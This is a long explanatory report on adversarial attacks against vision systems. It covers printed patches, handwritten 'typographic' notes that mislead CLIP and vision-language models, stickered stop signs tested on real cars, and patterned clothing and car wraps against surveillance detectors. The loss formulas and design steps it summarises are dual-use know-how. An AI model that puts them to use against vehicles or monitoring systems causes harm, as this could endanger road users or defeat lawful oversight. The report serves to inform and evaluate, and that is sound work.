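To measure success, the researchers digitally pasted patches of various sizes at random places in ImageNet photographs, using 400 test images for each size. They tested patches optimised against a single network, patches optimised against five together, and a black-box version optimised against four and tested on the fifth. They plotted the success rates as curves and gave no percentages for particular sizes in the text. They did write that a patch needs to be much larger than a perturbation made for one image if it is to work reliably on an unseen network, in any scene and at any location. All the patches did far better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster.

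These measurements were made on digital images. For the printed sticker, the paper offers only the banana photograph and a video, with no success rate. When the researchers tried the sticker on an image-recognition app it was not designed for, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggested that better allowance for printing might have helped, and advised readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. In the introduction, they claim more confidently that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle or the type of classifier.

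### An apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021 OpenAI researchers fooled the classifier CLIP by writing on a piece of paper. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. A user supplies candidate labels as phrases, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP returns the one whose representation is closest to that of the picture. Many pictures on the web contain words that also appear in their captions, which is presumably how CLIP learned to recognize written words.

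In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described units inside CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, to the word "spider" and to Spider-Man. The researchers then mislabelled household objects by hand. When they put a paper note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod and, as Gizmodo reported, with more confidence than it had given the right answer for the bare apple. They called this a *typographic attack*. OpenAI compared it to the adversarial patch but said it needs "no more technology than pen and paper". It is also a black-box attack, because the attacker only has to know that the model can read.

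The apple demonstration is a proof of concept and gives no success rate. To measure one, Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels. "Trash" changed the label to "waste container" in 95.4% of the photographs, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" in 62.2%, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" in 36.4%. They considered the best results competitive with the adversarial patch, though the two attacks were tested on different models. They had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

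Whether "iPod" is a mistake depends on the question, since the picture does contain the word, and a person asked for one label might hesitate over a photograph of a box marked "iPod". The mistake is clearer with the apple, because anyone can see that the note is false. The attack also tolerates a moving camera well because the wrong answer depends on what the note says, not on a precise pattern of pixels. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested whether such errors depend on the text's meaning, using two open vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Misleading text reduced the models' average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or restyling the text raised it only to 64.6%, but removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

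### Misleading notes and newer models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) repeated the apple test on a large scale. They photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object beside a handwritten sticky note that named something else, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. Nearly every model was almost always right when the writing was covered, but accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-like models when it was visible. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

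Large commercial models did much better. GPT-4o was right on 96.8% of the attacked photographs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 91.1%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini was right on 84.7%. Lu and colleagues later measured 99.1% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same photographs. The apple test, which places a handwritten note beside an object, is close to solved for these models.

Better-chosen words still mislead models. When another model wrote the misleading text to suit each picture, accuracy in Lu and colleagues' tests fell to 54.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and 4.5% for InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model. Many open models still use an image network of CLIP's type. Liu, Ye and colleagues traced the problem to components of such networks that respond mainly to text, and found that suppressing them makes the models considerably harder to mislead (*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept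 Localization*, 2026).

A robot that relies on CLIP can act on the mistake. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the requested object's name around simulated homes. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The researchers had added CLIP to the robot's software because the standard version used a detector that does not respond to written words. They also left out most of the 1,199 available trials because the robot often failed without any attack.

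Tests on the newest models cover different tasks. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that overlaid text could still sway commercial models judging whether a picture was AI-made, and that their reasoning modes were generally more susceptible. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested only reading, using pictures in which one phrase in thin outlines lies over another in soft shading. People read the shaded phrase correctly 96.3% of the time. None of the six models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, exceeded 1%, even when told where to look. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the same models read the shaded phrase in at least 93.7% of them.

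## The stickered stop sign and self-driving cars

The stickered stop sign has the most obvious consequence of any famous adversarial example. A car that misses a stop sign can drive into crossing traffic, and anyone can put stickers on a sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a few black and white rectangular stickers to make a classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45". People have shown the picture ever since as evidence about self-driving cars, although the experiment did not test one and used a car only to carry the phone that filmed the sign.

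### Designing the stickers

Like the makers of the 3D-printed turtle, Eykholt and colleagues averaged over many views, but they thought simulated views alone might miss physical effects. So they photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then varied the photographs further by cropping, brightening and distorting them.

Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

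λ · ‖*M* · δ‖ + NPS + E₍ₓ ∼ X₎ [ *J*( *f*(*x* + *T*(*M* · δ)), *y*′ ) ]

The last term steers the classifier *f* towards the wrong label *y*′, here "Speed Limit 45". *J* is the loss for that label when *f* receives a photograph *x* with the stickers added. E averages this loss over the set of photographs *X*, and *T* turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each one. An attacker can't repaint the scenery behind a sign, so the mask *M*, a grid of ones and zeros, confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises large changes.

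The software uses a non-printability score (NPS) because printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies the distances between that colour and all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the results. If the printer can match a colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds nothing to the score.

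The researchers first let the search change any part of the sign, with a penalty that favoured a few strong changes over many weak ones. This showed where the classifier was most easily misled. They then drew a mask over those areas, in shapes that resemble graffiti, and ran the search again. They intended the stickers to "hide in the human psyche", reasoning that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them. The experiments tested only classifiers, not whether people would overlook the stickers.

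### Fifteen photographs and a drive

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built themselves, not a system taken from a car. The first, a small network that sorted US road signs into 17 types, got 91% of its test images right. The second, trained on German signs with the stop signs replaced by US ones, got 95.7% right. The attack was white-box, meaning it relied on access to the model's internals, but the researchers argued that a real attacker could obtain a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering.

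| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Photographs from fixed positions | Video frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| "LOVE/HATE" graffiti stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white rectangles | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangles | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

All these figures are for the chosen wrong label, which was "Speed Limit 80" for the German classifier.

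The 100% success rate for the rectangles comes from 15 photographs, each taken from a different position between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. The classifier labelled all of them "Speed Limit 45", sometimes by a narrow margin. At 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, it gave that label 37% confidence and "stop" 31%. Its average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" over the 15 photographs was about 62%. The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign.

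In the road test, a driver approached the sign along a straight track from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph, while a phone on the car recorded video. The researchers expected a self-driving car to classify only some frames and take a majority vote, so they sampled every tenth frame. The classifier labelled a clean sign correctly in every sampled frame.

The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, whereas a car would first have to find the sign. They disclosed this, but they also argued that an attack with high success rates in both kinds of test was likely to work in conditions that cars commonly encounter.

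### The cropping objection

Four researchers at the University of Illinois were already sceptical when an early version of the stickered-sign paper appeared. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they had printed their own adversarial stop signs and simulated a car driving past them, and the patterns had made little difference to a detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stickered-sign paper's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures, and found those in the videos about as well as real ones. Full-resolution copies supplied by the stickers' designers gave similar results.

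Lu and colleagues did not consider an attack on a road-sign classifier a threat in itself, because software that labels close-ups of signs is useful only as part of a detector. They also thought that the cropping explained the result. The stickers were supposed to work from many distances and angles, but cropping a picture closely to the sign and resizing it removes most of the differences that distance and angle make. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is rarely exact. A common standard counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The pattern therefore lands in a different part of the box each time. The classifiers also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where changing a few pixels matters more.

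Eykholt and colleagues later repeated their test with partly random crops that always kept most of the sign. The US classifier's rate of "Speed Limit 45" labels fell to 70%, and the German classifier output the target label 60% of the time. But the two classifiers still misclassified the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Careful cropping had therefore raised the success rate for the target label, but it couldn't account for the whole effect. The new test still used classifiers, so it didn't answer the objection about detectors.

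The Illinois researchers had claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector. Their title included the qualifier "(currently)", which soon proved necessary. In December 2017, three of them published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which included physical objects. Their altered stop sign needed an extreme pattern, and a rival group complained that even a person would have trouble seeing the sign against the background they had chosen.

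### Signs that detectors miss

The next attack targeted YOLO v2, which divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. The detector reports a stop sign if even one box has a high enough score for "stop sign". Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore had their software repeatedly lower the highest stop-sign score among the boxes until none passed the threshold. Their first attempts failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as the Illinois researchers had predicted. They fixed this by randomly changing the sign's position and rotation during this process.

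The researchers put two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it while approaching from 30 feet away. YOLO missed the sign in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. On the same videos, Faster R-CNN, which the stickers weren't designed to fool, missed it in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. The researchers acknowledged that they had attacked a detector in isolation, and that whether the attack would work on a complete driving system was an open question. At 25 mph a car covers 30 feet in less than a second, so a driving system would need to detect the sign well before the point where these videos begin.

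In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues attacked the object detector Faster R-CNN with the averaging method used for the turtle. They changed only the red part of the stop sign, leaving the word STOP in white. In a parking lot, they put an altered sign next to a real one and filmed while driving towards both at 5 to 15 mph, starting from about 200 feet away. The detector found the real sign in every frame. One altered sign, designed to be detected as a person, appeared in 405 frames. The detector labelled it "person" in 190 of them, found nothing in 214, and detected a stop sign in one. The other two altered signs appeared in 445 and 367 frames, and the detector never identified either as a stop sign.

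So white-box attacks on detectors do work, even when the camera is in a slowly moving car, but they transferred much less well to other detectors. When Chen and colleagues tested photographs of their untargeted sign on seven other detectors, six detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs. The "person" sign transferred better, though four of the seven still detected a stop sign in most of its photographs. The researchers also pointed out that a real car probably wouldn't use an off-the-shelf detector that detects objects such as sports balls.

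The paper includes four ordinary stop signs with stickers, graffiti, weather damage or foreign lettering. The detector found all four, three of them with 99% confidence. This is evidence against a common reading of the famous picture, that any vandalised sign confuses a computer. The designed pattern caused the errors, and ordinary graffiti usually doesn't have the same effect.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

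Carmakers keep the workings of their software secret, so tests on real cars are usually black-box. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) described the first such test on a production sign-recognition system. The researchers, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time recognised no others. They designed about 1,500 altered signs to fool their own classifier, displayed them on a television, photographed the screen from many angles, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled it more than 90% of the time. The researchers picked some of these by eye, printed them, and put them up on a test track in Israel's Negev desert.

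About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Morgulis and colleagues had at first expected fewer than 5% to transfer. The 40% applies only to a small selection of the best designs, because most of the 1,500 were never tested on the track. Some signs made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success, but they counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure.

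The best-known tests on Teslas didn't involve stop signs. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, put small stickers on the road at an intersection with no painted lane lines. According to Packt's account of the technical report, the car's steering software treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and guided the car into the oncoming lane. The report found that the software recognised lanes well in ordinary conditions. The lab also took control of the steering with a gamepad, but it had to hack the car first. It said the sticker test needed no hacking.

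Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. That reply assumes an attentive driver, so it doesn't cover a car without one. Elon Musk called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual" on Twitter, the South China Morning Post reported. Researchers disagree about how realistic the test was. Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane in real driving conditions. Experts told FreightWaves in *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* that the test highlighted safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

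McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) described how the security company's researchers put a tiny sticker on a 35 mph speed-limit sign, which made a Mobileye camera read the limit as 85. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, sped up as a result, so the error affected the cars' driving as well as the label. But the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, and Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee didn't consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and Mobileye's latest system didn't make the same mistake.

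Each of these tests used one brand of car or one camera system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from brands that sell widely in the United States. They chose the three published attacks that had worked in the physical world on detectors other than the ones they were designed against, including the 2018 stop-sign stickers, and designed each against two public detectors. They drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage. Not every car reads both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, and they tried each three times.

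In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. The other two both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful combinations used the 2018 stickers, whose transfer rate in the original outdoor test had been only 18.9%. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the car's maker but didn't name the car, as they had agreed with the manufacturers.

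The reproduced attacks do not appear to have been weaker than the originals. None of the three teams had released its code, but Wang and colleagues consulted all three, and in white-box tests their copies did about as well as the originals or better. The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the video frames in which a detector missed a sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign and checked only what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked.

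They also ruled out that the cars had looked the signs up on a map, because no map shows a temporary sign on the roof of a garage. They looked into the sign readers of 13 brands, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the software uses anything but the camera.

### One glimpse is enough

An attack's success rate per frame can differ greatly from its success rate per drive, because a car may need to detect a sign only once. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds after losing sight of it, but those three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers call this design *spatial memorization*.

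If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, hiding a sign from the car becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose the car gets ten independent looks at a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of looks has to work in all ten, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign in only 10% of looks has to work just once. The probability that it fails in all ten is also 0.9¹⁰, so it succeeds about 65% of the time.

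If a car looks *m* times and an attack works in each look with probability *p*, hiding a sign succeeds with probability *p*ᵐ because it must work every time, while faking one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ because it only has to work once. Wang and colleagues consider two to five looks realistic at normal speeds. With five looks and a *p* of 50%, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%, although both attacks would get the same score if measured by the share of frames in which they worked.

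The success rate usually varies with distance, so their full formula for hiding a sign divides the approach into *n* stretches of road:

SysHA = ∏ᵢ (*f*ᵢ)^(*d* / *nvt*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch *i*, *d* is the distance at which the car would normally detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the time it needs to detect and store a sign. The number of looks is *d*/(*vt*). For example, a car that detects a sign at 30 metres, drives at 25 mph and needs one second gets fewer than three looks.

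An attack that does well on average can still fail if it is weak at one range of distances. In white-box tests, the 2018 stickers hid the stop sign in all frames at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, but the formula gives a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the original stickered sign, which was classified as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of frames. If ten frames are independent and the car takes a majority vote, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, "Speed Limit 45" wins about 99% of the time. The chance that all ten frames get that label, leaving none in which the car could detect a stop sign, is about 19%. The stickers' effect on a car would therefore depend heavily on software that the experiment didn't include. Wang and colleagues left attacks that change one sign into another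 for later work, but noted that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in memory.

A car's successive looks at a sign aren't independent, since the same light and stickers affect all of them. An attack that works in one look is probably more likely to work in the next, so multiplying the success rates for each look may make hiding the sign seem harder than it is. The tests on real cars fit this, because every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three.

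Memory is probably not the whole reason the cars did so well, either. The one car that showed no such memory still resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign display, and the car that was fooled by two attacks did have it. Much of the gap may arise because attacks designed for one model often fail on another. Although the formula suggests that fake signs are the greater danger, Wang and colleagues didn't test any on the four cars. Fake signs would also create a different risk, since a car that brakes for a nonexistent stop sign could be hit from behind.

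### What investigators found after real crashes

The best-known fatal crashes of partly automated cars in these years did not involve altered signs. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the software. In California in 2018, another Tesla steered out of its lane and into a highway barrier while the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Although nobody had put anything on the road, that crash resembled the Keen Lab test because the software followed the wrong path and the driver didn't intervene.

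The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, has more to do with image recognition. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept relabeling her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In this report's terms, the crash was an ordinary error, but like the sign tests, it shows how much a car's behavior depends on what its software does with the model's labels.

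After the Tesla crashes, the board recommended checking that drivers pay attention and restricting the software to the roads it was designed for. The US road-safety regulator did intervene over stop signs in 2022, but that was because Tesla had deliberately programmed a test version of its driving software to roll slowly through some of them when no other traffic was around. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars.

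Critics of the stickered sign also ask why an attacker would bother. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, and protesters have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The stickers' one advantage for a saboteur is that people still see a stop sign and have no reason to report it, but the stickers have to work on the particular cars that pass.

### From signs to whole driving systems

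Later research has moved from testing single labels towards testing how the whole car behaves, mostly in simulation. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested adversarial examples against complete driving programs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and called for a standard public ranking of how well such programs resist them. In the same simulator, *AD2* (2026) found that interfering with only some of the camera's frames made advanced driving programs perform much worse. Its attacks reach the camera through sound or electromagnetic signals, so they don't require altering a sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which covers security problems in vehicle vision, cites attacks on laser sensors and 3D detection as well as on traffic signs.

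A result from September 2026 concerns distance. Some vehicles and robots judge depth with two cameras side by side. Software matches each point in the left picture to the same point in the right one, and the nearer an object is, the further it shifts between the two. A repeating pattern makes the match ambiguous, because one stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*)

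where *C* measures how badly point *x* matches after a shift of *d* pixels, *s* is the spacing of the stripes, and *n* is any whole number. If the true shift is 20 pixels and the stripes are 5 pixels apart, a shift of 25 fits equally well. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so an object 10 metres away would appear to be 8 metres away.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in AI models and in conventional algorithms. Not every pattern works. In one test for *DepthVanish*,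 a small patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away and its distance was estimated at 7.1 metres, so the researchers had to design a more elaborate one.

The stop-sign stickers were calculated to affect models, but the stripes on a fence can cause a depth error with no attacker involved, which is why Rampazzi calls this a safety problem. For conventional software, her team's remedy is to recognise when a repeated pattern makes the match ambiguous and keep the system from choosing a wrong distance. For AI models, they changed the model itself instead of training it on more pictures of stripes.

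## Clothing, makeup and car wraps against surveillance

Artists, activists and some researchers have used methods similar to those in the stop-sign experiments to try to keep surveillance software from noticing or identifying people. They hope to protect people, whereas a successful stop-sign attack would endanger the people in the car.

Surveillance software does several jobs, which accounts of these demonstrations often confuse. A *person detector* finds human figures in a picture. A *face detector* finds faces, and *face recognition* compares a face with stored ones to identify the person. A pattern designed against one of these may have no effect on the others, so the claim that a shirt fools AI cameras is too vague unless it specifies the software.

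### Makeup for a detector that went out of use

CV Dazzle is a series of makeup and hair designs that the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. The name comes from the "dazzle" patterns on First World War ships, which made a ship's size and direction hard to judge. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the first designs targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which was then in wide use.

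Viola-Jones checks each part of a picture in 20 to 25 stages by comparing the brightness of neighbouring areas, a kind of feature its designers chose by hand. In a typical face, for example, the eye sockets are darker than the bridge of the nose, and the area under the nose is in shadow. Harvey reversed some of these light and dark areas with makeup and hair. Face recognition can't start until a detector has found a face, so defeating the detector also prevented recognition.

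Harvey tested photographs of five designs against four versions of the detector in OpenCV, a free software library. The detector missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. He used still photographs lit like passport pictures and tested the detector on its own, not a complete surveillance system.

Convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from large collections of pictures, replaced Viola-Jones in security systems between about 2013 and 2016. According to Harvey, a design would have to disrupt the geometric relationships between the parts of the face to defeat them. Reversing a few areas of light and dark isn't enough. The New York Times commissioned a design in December 2013 and introduced the idea to a large audience, just as Viola-Jones was starting to go out of use. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the first five designs, and in 2020 he showed two new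 ones meant for neural networks.

Harvey attributes many reports that CV Dazzle "doesn't work" to people trying an old pattern on new software, and complains that journalists confuse face detection with face recognition. The original publicity may have contributed to that confusion. For the 2010 thesis show, he advertised "scientifically proven looks" that could prevent "face detection, tracking and recognition". The claim was defensible while nearly every system depended on one detector, but people kept sharing the pictures long afterwards. He was more cautious with HyperFace, a 2015 textile pattern that the Viola-Jones detector falsely detects as many faces. He never sold it, because he thought it would work as camouflage only temporarily.

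Face paint can still affect newer face-recognition software, but the effect varies between systems. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed striped and chevron patterns against some face-recognition networks and tested them on others. In a simulation, one chevron pattern reduced the accuracy of the network it was designed for, a version of FaceNet, to 3.7%. With the same pattern, another convolutional network was still 83.1% accurate, and a transformer, a newer kind of network, was 70.8% accurate. The researchers also tested three patterns with 1,120 photographs of 20 people and found that the simulations had overstated the effect. They tested research models, not a police or commercial system.

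### Hiding a person from a detector

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames to make face-recognition software fail to identify the wearer or identify someone else. They optimised each pattern over many pictures of the wearer to allow for changes in pose. They also introduced the score for unprintable colours that was later used to design the stop-sign stickers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call the results of such glasses significant, but note that the results are sensitive to how the camera captures the picture and that ordinary users would struggle to make good copies.

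The best-known attack on person detection used a printed board about 40 centimetres square. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed it for *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), with full access to YOLOv2, one of the detectors used in the stop-sign experiments. People are harder targets than stop signs because they vary in shape, pose and clothing, so the researchers optimised the pattern on photographs of many different pedestrians. One version came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

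Their main test pasted the pattern digitally onto people in a standard set of photographs. YOLOv2 detected 26.46% of the people with the best pattern and 87.14% with a square of random noise. The figure for unaltered photographs is 100% by definition, because the researchers counted only the people YOLOv2 had already found in them.

Their evidence for the printed board was a video and the remark that it seems to work quite well if the person holds it in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and they did not test it on an actual security system. Even so, they suggested that a T-shirt based on the method could make someone "virtually invisible" to surveillance cameras that use YOLO. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) went further, describing a picture to hang around the neck that "renders you invisible"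 to cameras with object-recognition software, not just those that use YOLO.

Later that year, researchers at the University of Maryland and Facebook put such a pattern on clothing and measured how much of the effect survived. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, began with digital tests. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. A pattern designed against YOLOv2 gave these scores for detecting people:

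| Pasted over each person | YOLOv2 | A version of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey patch | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Pattern designed against YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 21.5 |

The pattern transferred well in these digital tests, but the plain grey patch caused more than half of the drop for Faster R-CNN. Covering someone's torso with anything makes them harder to detect, so a test without a plain patch for comparison can make a pattern look more effective than it is.

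The researchers next photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations. The posters worked less well than the digital patches. The YOLOv2 pattern did poorly when held upside down, which suggests that its arrangement mattered, not just its loud colours. To find out what weakened the effect, the researchers also made paper dolls by printing pictures of people and dressing them in small printed patterns. These did only slightly better than the posters, so the researchers mainly blamed the camera, which reduces the picture to pixels and compresses it.

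Finally, they printed eight designs on clothing and photographed someone wearing each one at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. The best sweatshirts kept YOLOv2 from detecting any part of the wearer in about half the photographs. They did not work as well against other detectors. One detector that had been especially vulnerable to the posters performed well against the shirts, perhaps because patterned clothes look more like its training pictures than large posters do. The researchers also tried to allow for creases when designing one pattern, but this made it less effective.

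A 50% success rate per photograph is a striking result about detectors, but it would be poor protection from a video camera. Like a car's camera approaching a stop sign, a surveillance camera captures many images, and one detection may be enough. If the images were independent, the sweatshirt would evade detection in ten of them in a row only about once in a thousand times. *AI Security*, an excerpt from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book on attacks against machine learning, includes a picture of the sweatshirt with a caption saying that it works only in a controlled setting and is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

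### Clothes on sale

Several companies now sell patterned clothing meant to counter surveillance. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist wore some of it in front of an Imou home security camera. The camera is popular in Europe and sends an alert to the owner's phone when it detects a person. Every garment from two of the brands, AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo, kept the camera from sending an alert. This is better evidence than a test on research software because people use the camera in their homes, but the test involved only one person walking past one camera model.

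The same garments failed against software that estimates the position of a person's limbs. Glasses designed to block or reflect infrared light stopped an iPhone from recognising the journalist's face but didn't prevent the camera's alert, which depends on detecting a person rather than identifying a face. The products cost from $8 for a mask to $770 for a knitted garment.

### Number plates and Florida's law

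In the United States, much of the recent work is about automatic number-plate readers, especially those made by Flock Safety. Their software also records a car's make, colour and other visible features, so police can search for a car without knowing its plate.

The musician and engineer Benn Jordan demonstrated a license plate sticker with small dots that leave the characters readable to people but can cause an automated plate reader to miss or misread the plate. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, from December 2025, doesn't give a success rate or specify which company's reader he used. It is mainly about whether the sticker is legal in Florida, which had recently broadened its law against obscuring plates. According to Carscoops, the law now covers devices that interfere with a plate's "detectability" or the ability to record it, as well as its legibility, and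 offenders could go to jail.

Florida's definition appears to cover an adversarial example that no person would notice. Louis Rossmann, a right-to-repair campaigner, argued that the state had effectively criminalised tools that challenge surveillance, even when people can still read the plate and the driver has committed no other crime. A defender of the law could answer that plates exist to identify cars, and that police now do much of this by machine. Carscoops found it unclear whether lawmakers had intended to ban such experiments.

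### The Toyota at DEF CON

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The pattern was meant to keep a camera's software from recognising a vehicle, although the camera could still film the car. Working with Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, Swearingen drove the Yaris past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

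Swearingen said that he ran about 31 million tests and found patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. rawveg (2026) adds in *The Camouflage Hoodie* that Swearingen took apart the detection model installed on Flock cameras. His experiment therefore came much closer to a deployed product than most earlier ones, and the drive involved an actual Flock camera.

The first reports appeared before Donut Media released its video. Carscoops ran the confident headline *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*, but noted in the article that the result came from a single test. Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the patterns could "successfully prevent" surveillance cameras from detecting vehicles.

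The video showed a much weaker result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported in September that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered its bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

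The article doesn't mention a comparison with a plain wrap over the windows, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from hiding the glass. Wu and colleagues' grey patch is a reason to think that hiding the glass may have mattered. Carscoops concluded that the car had "barely" beaten the camera and called the method wildly impractical, partly because people would spot it so easily.

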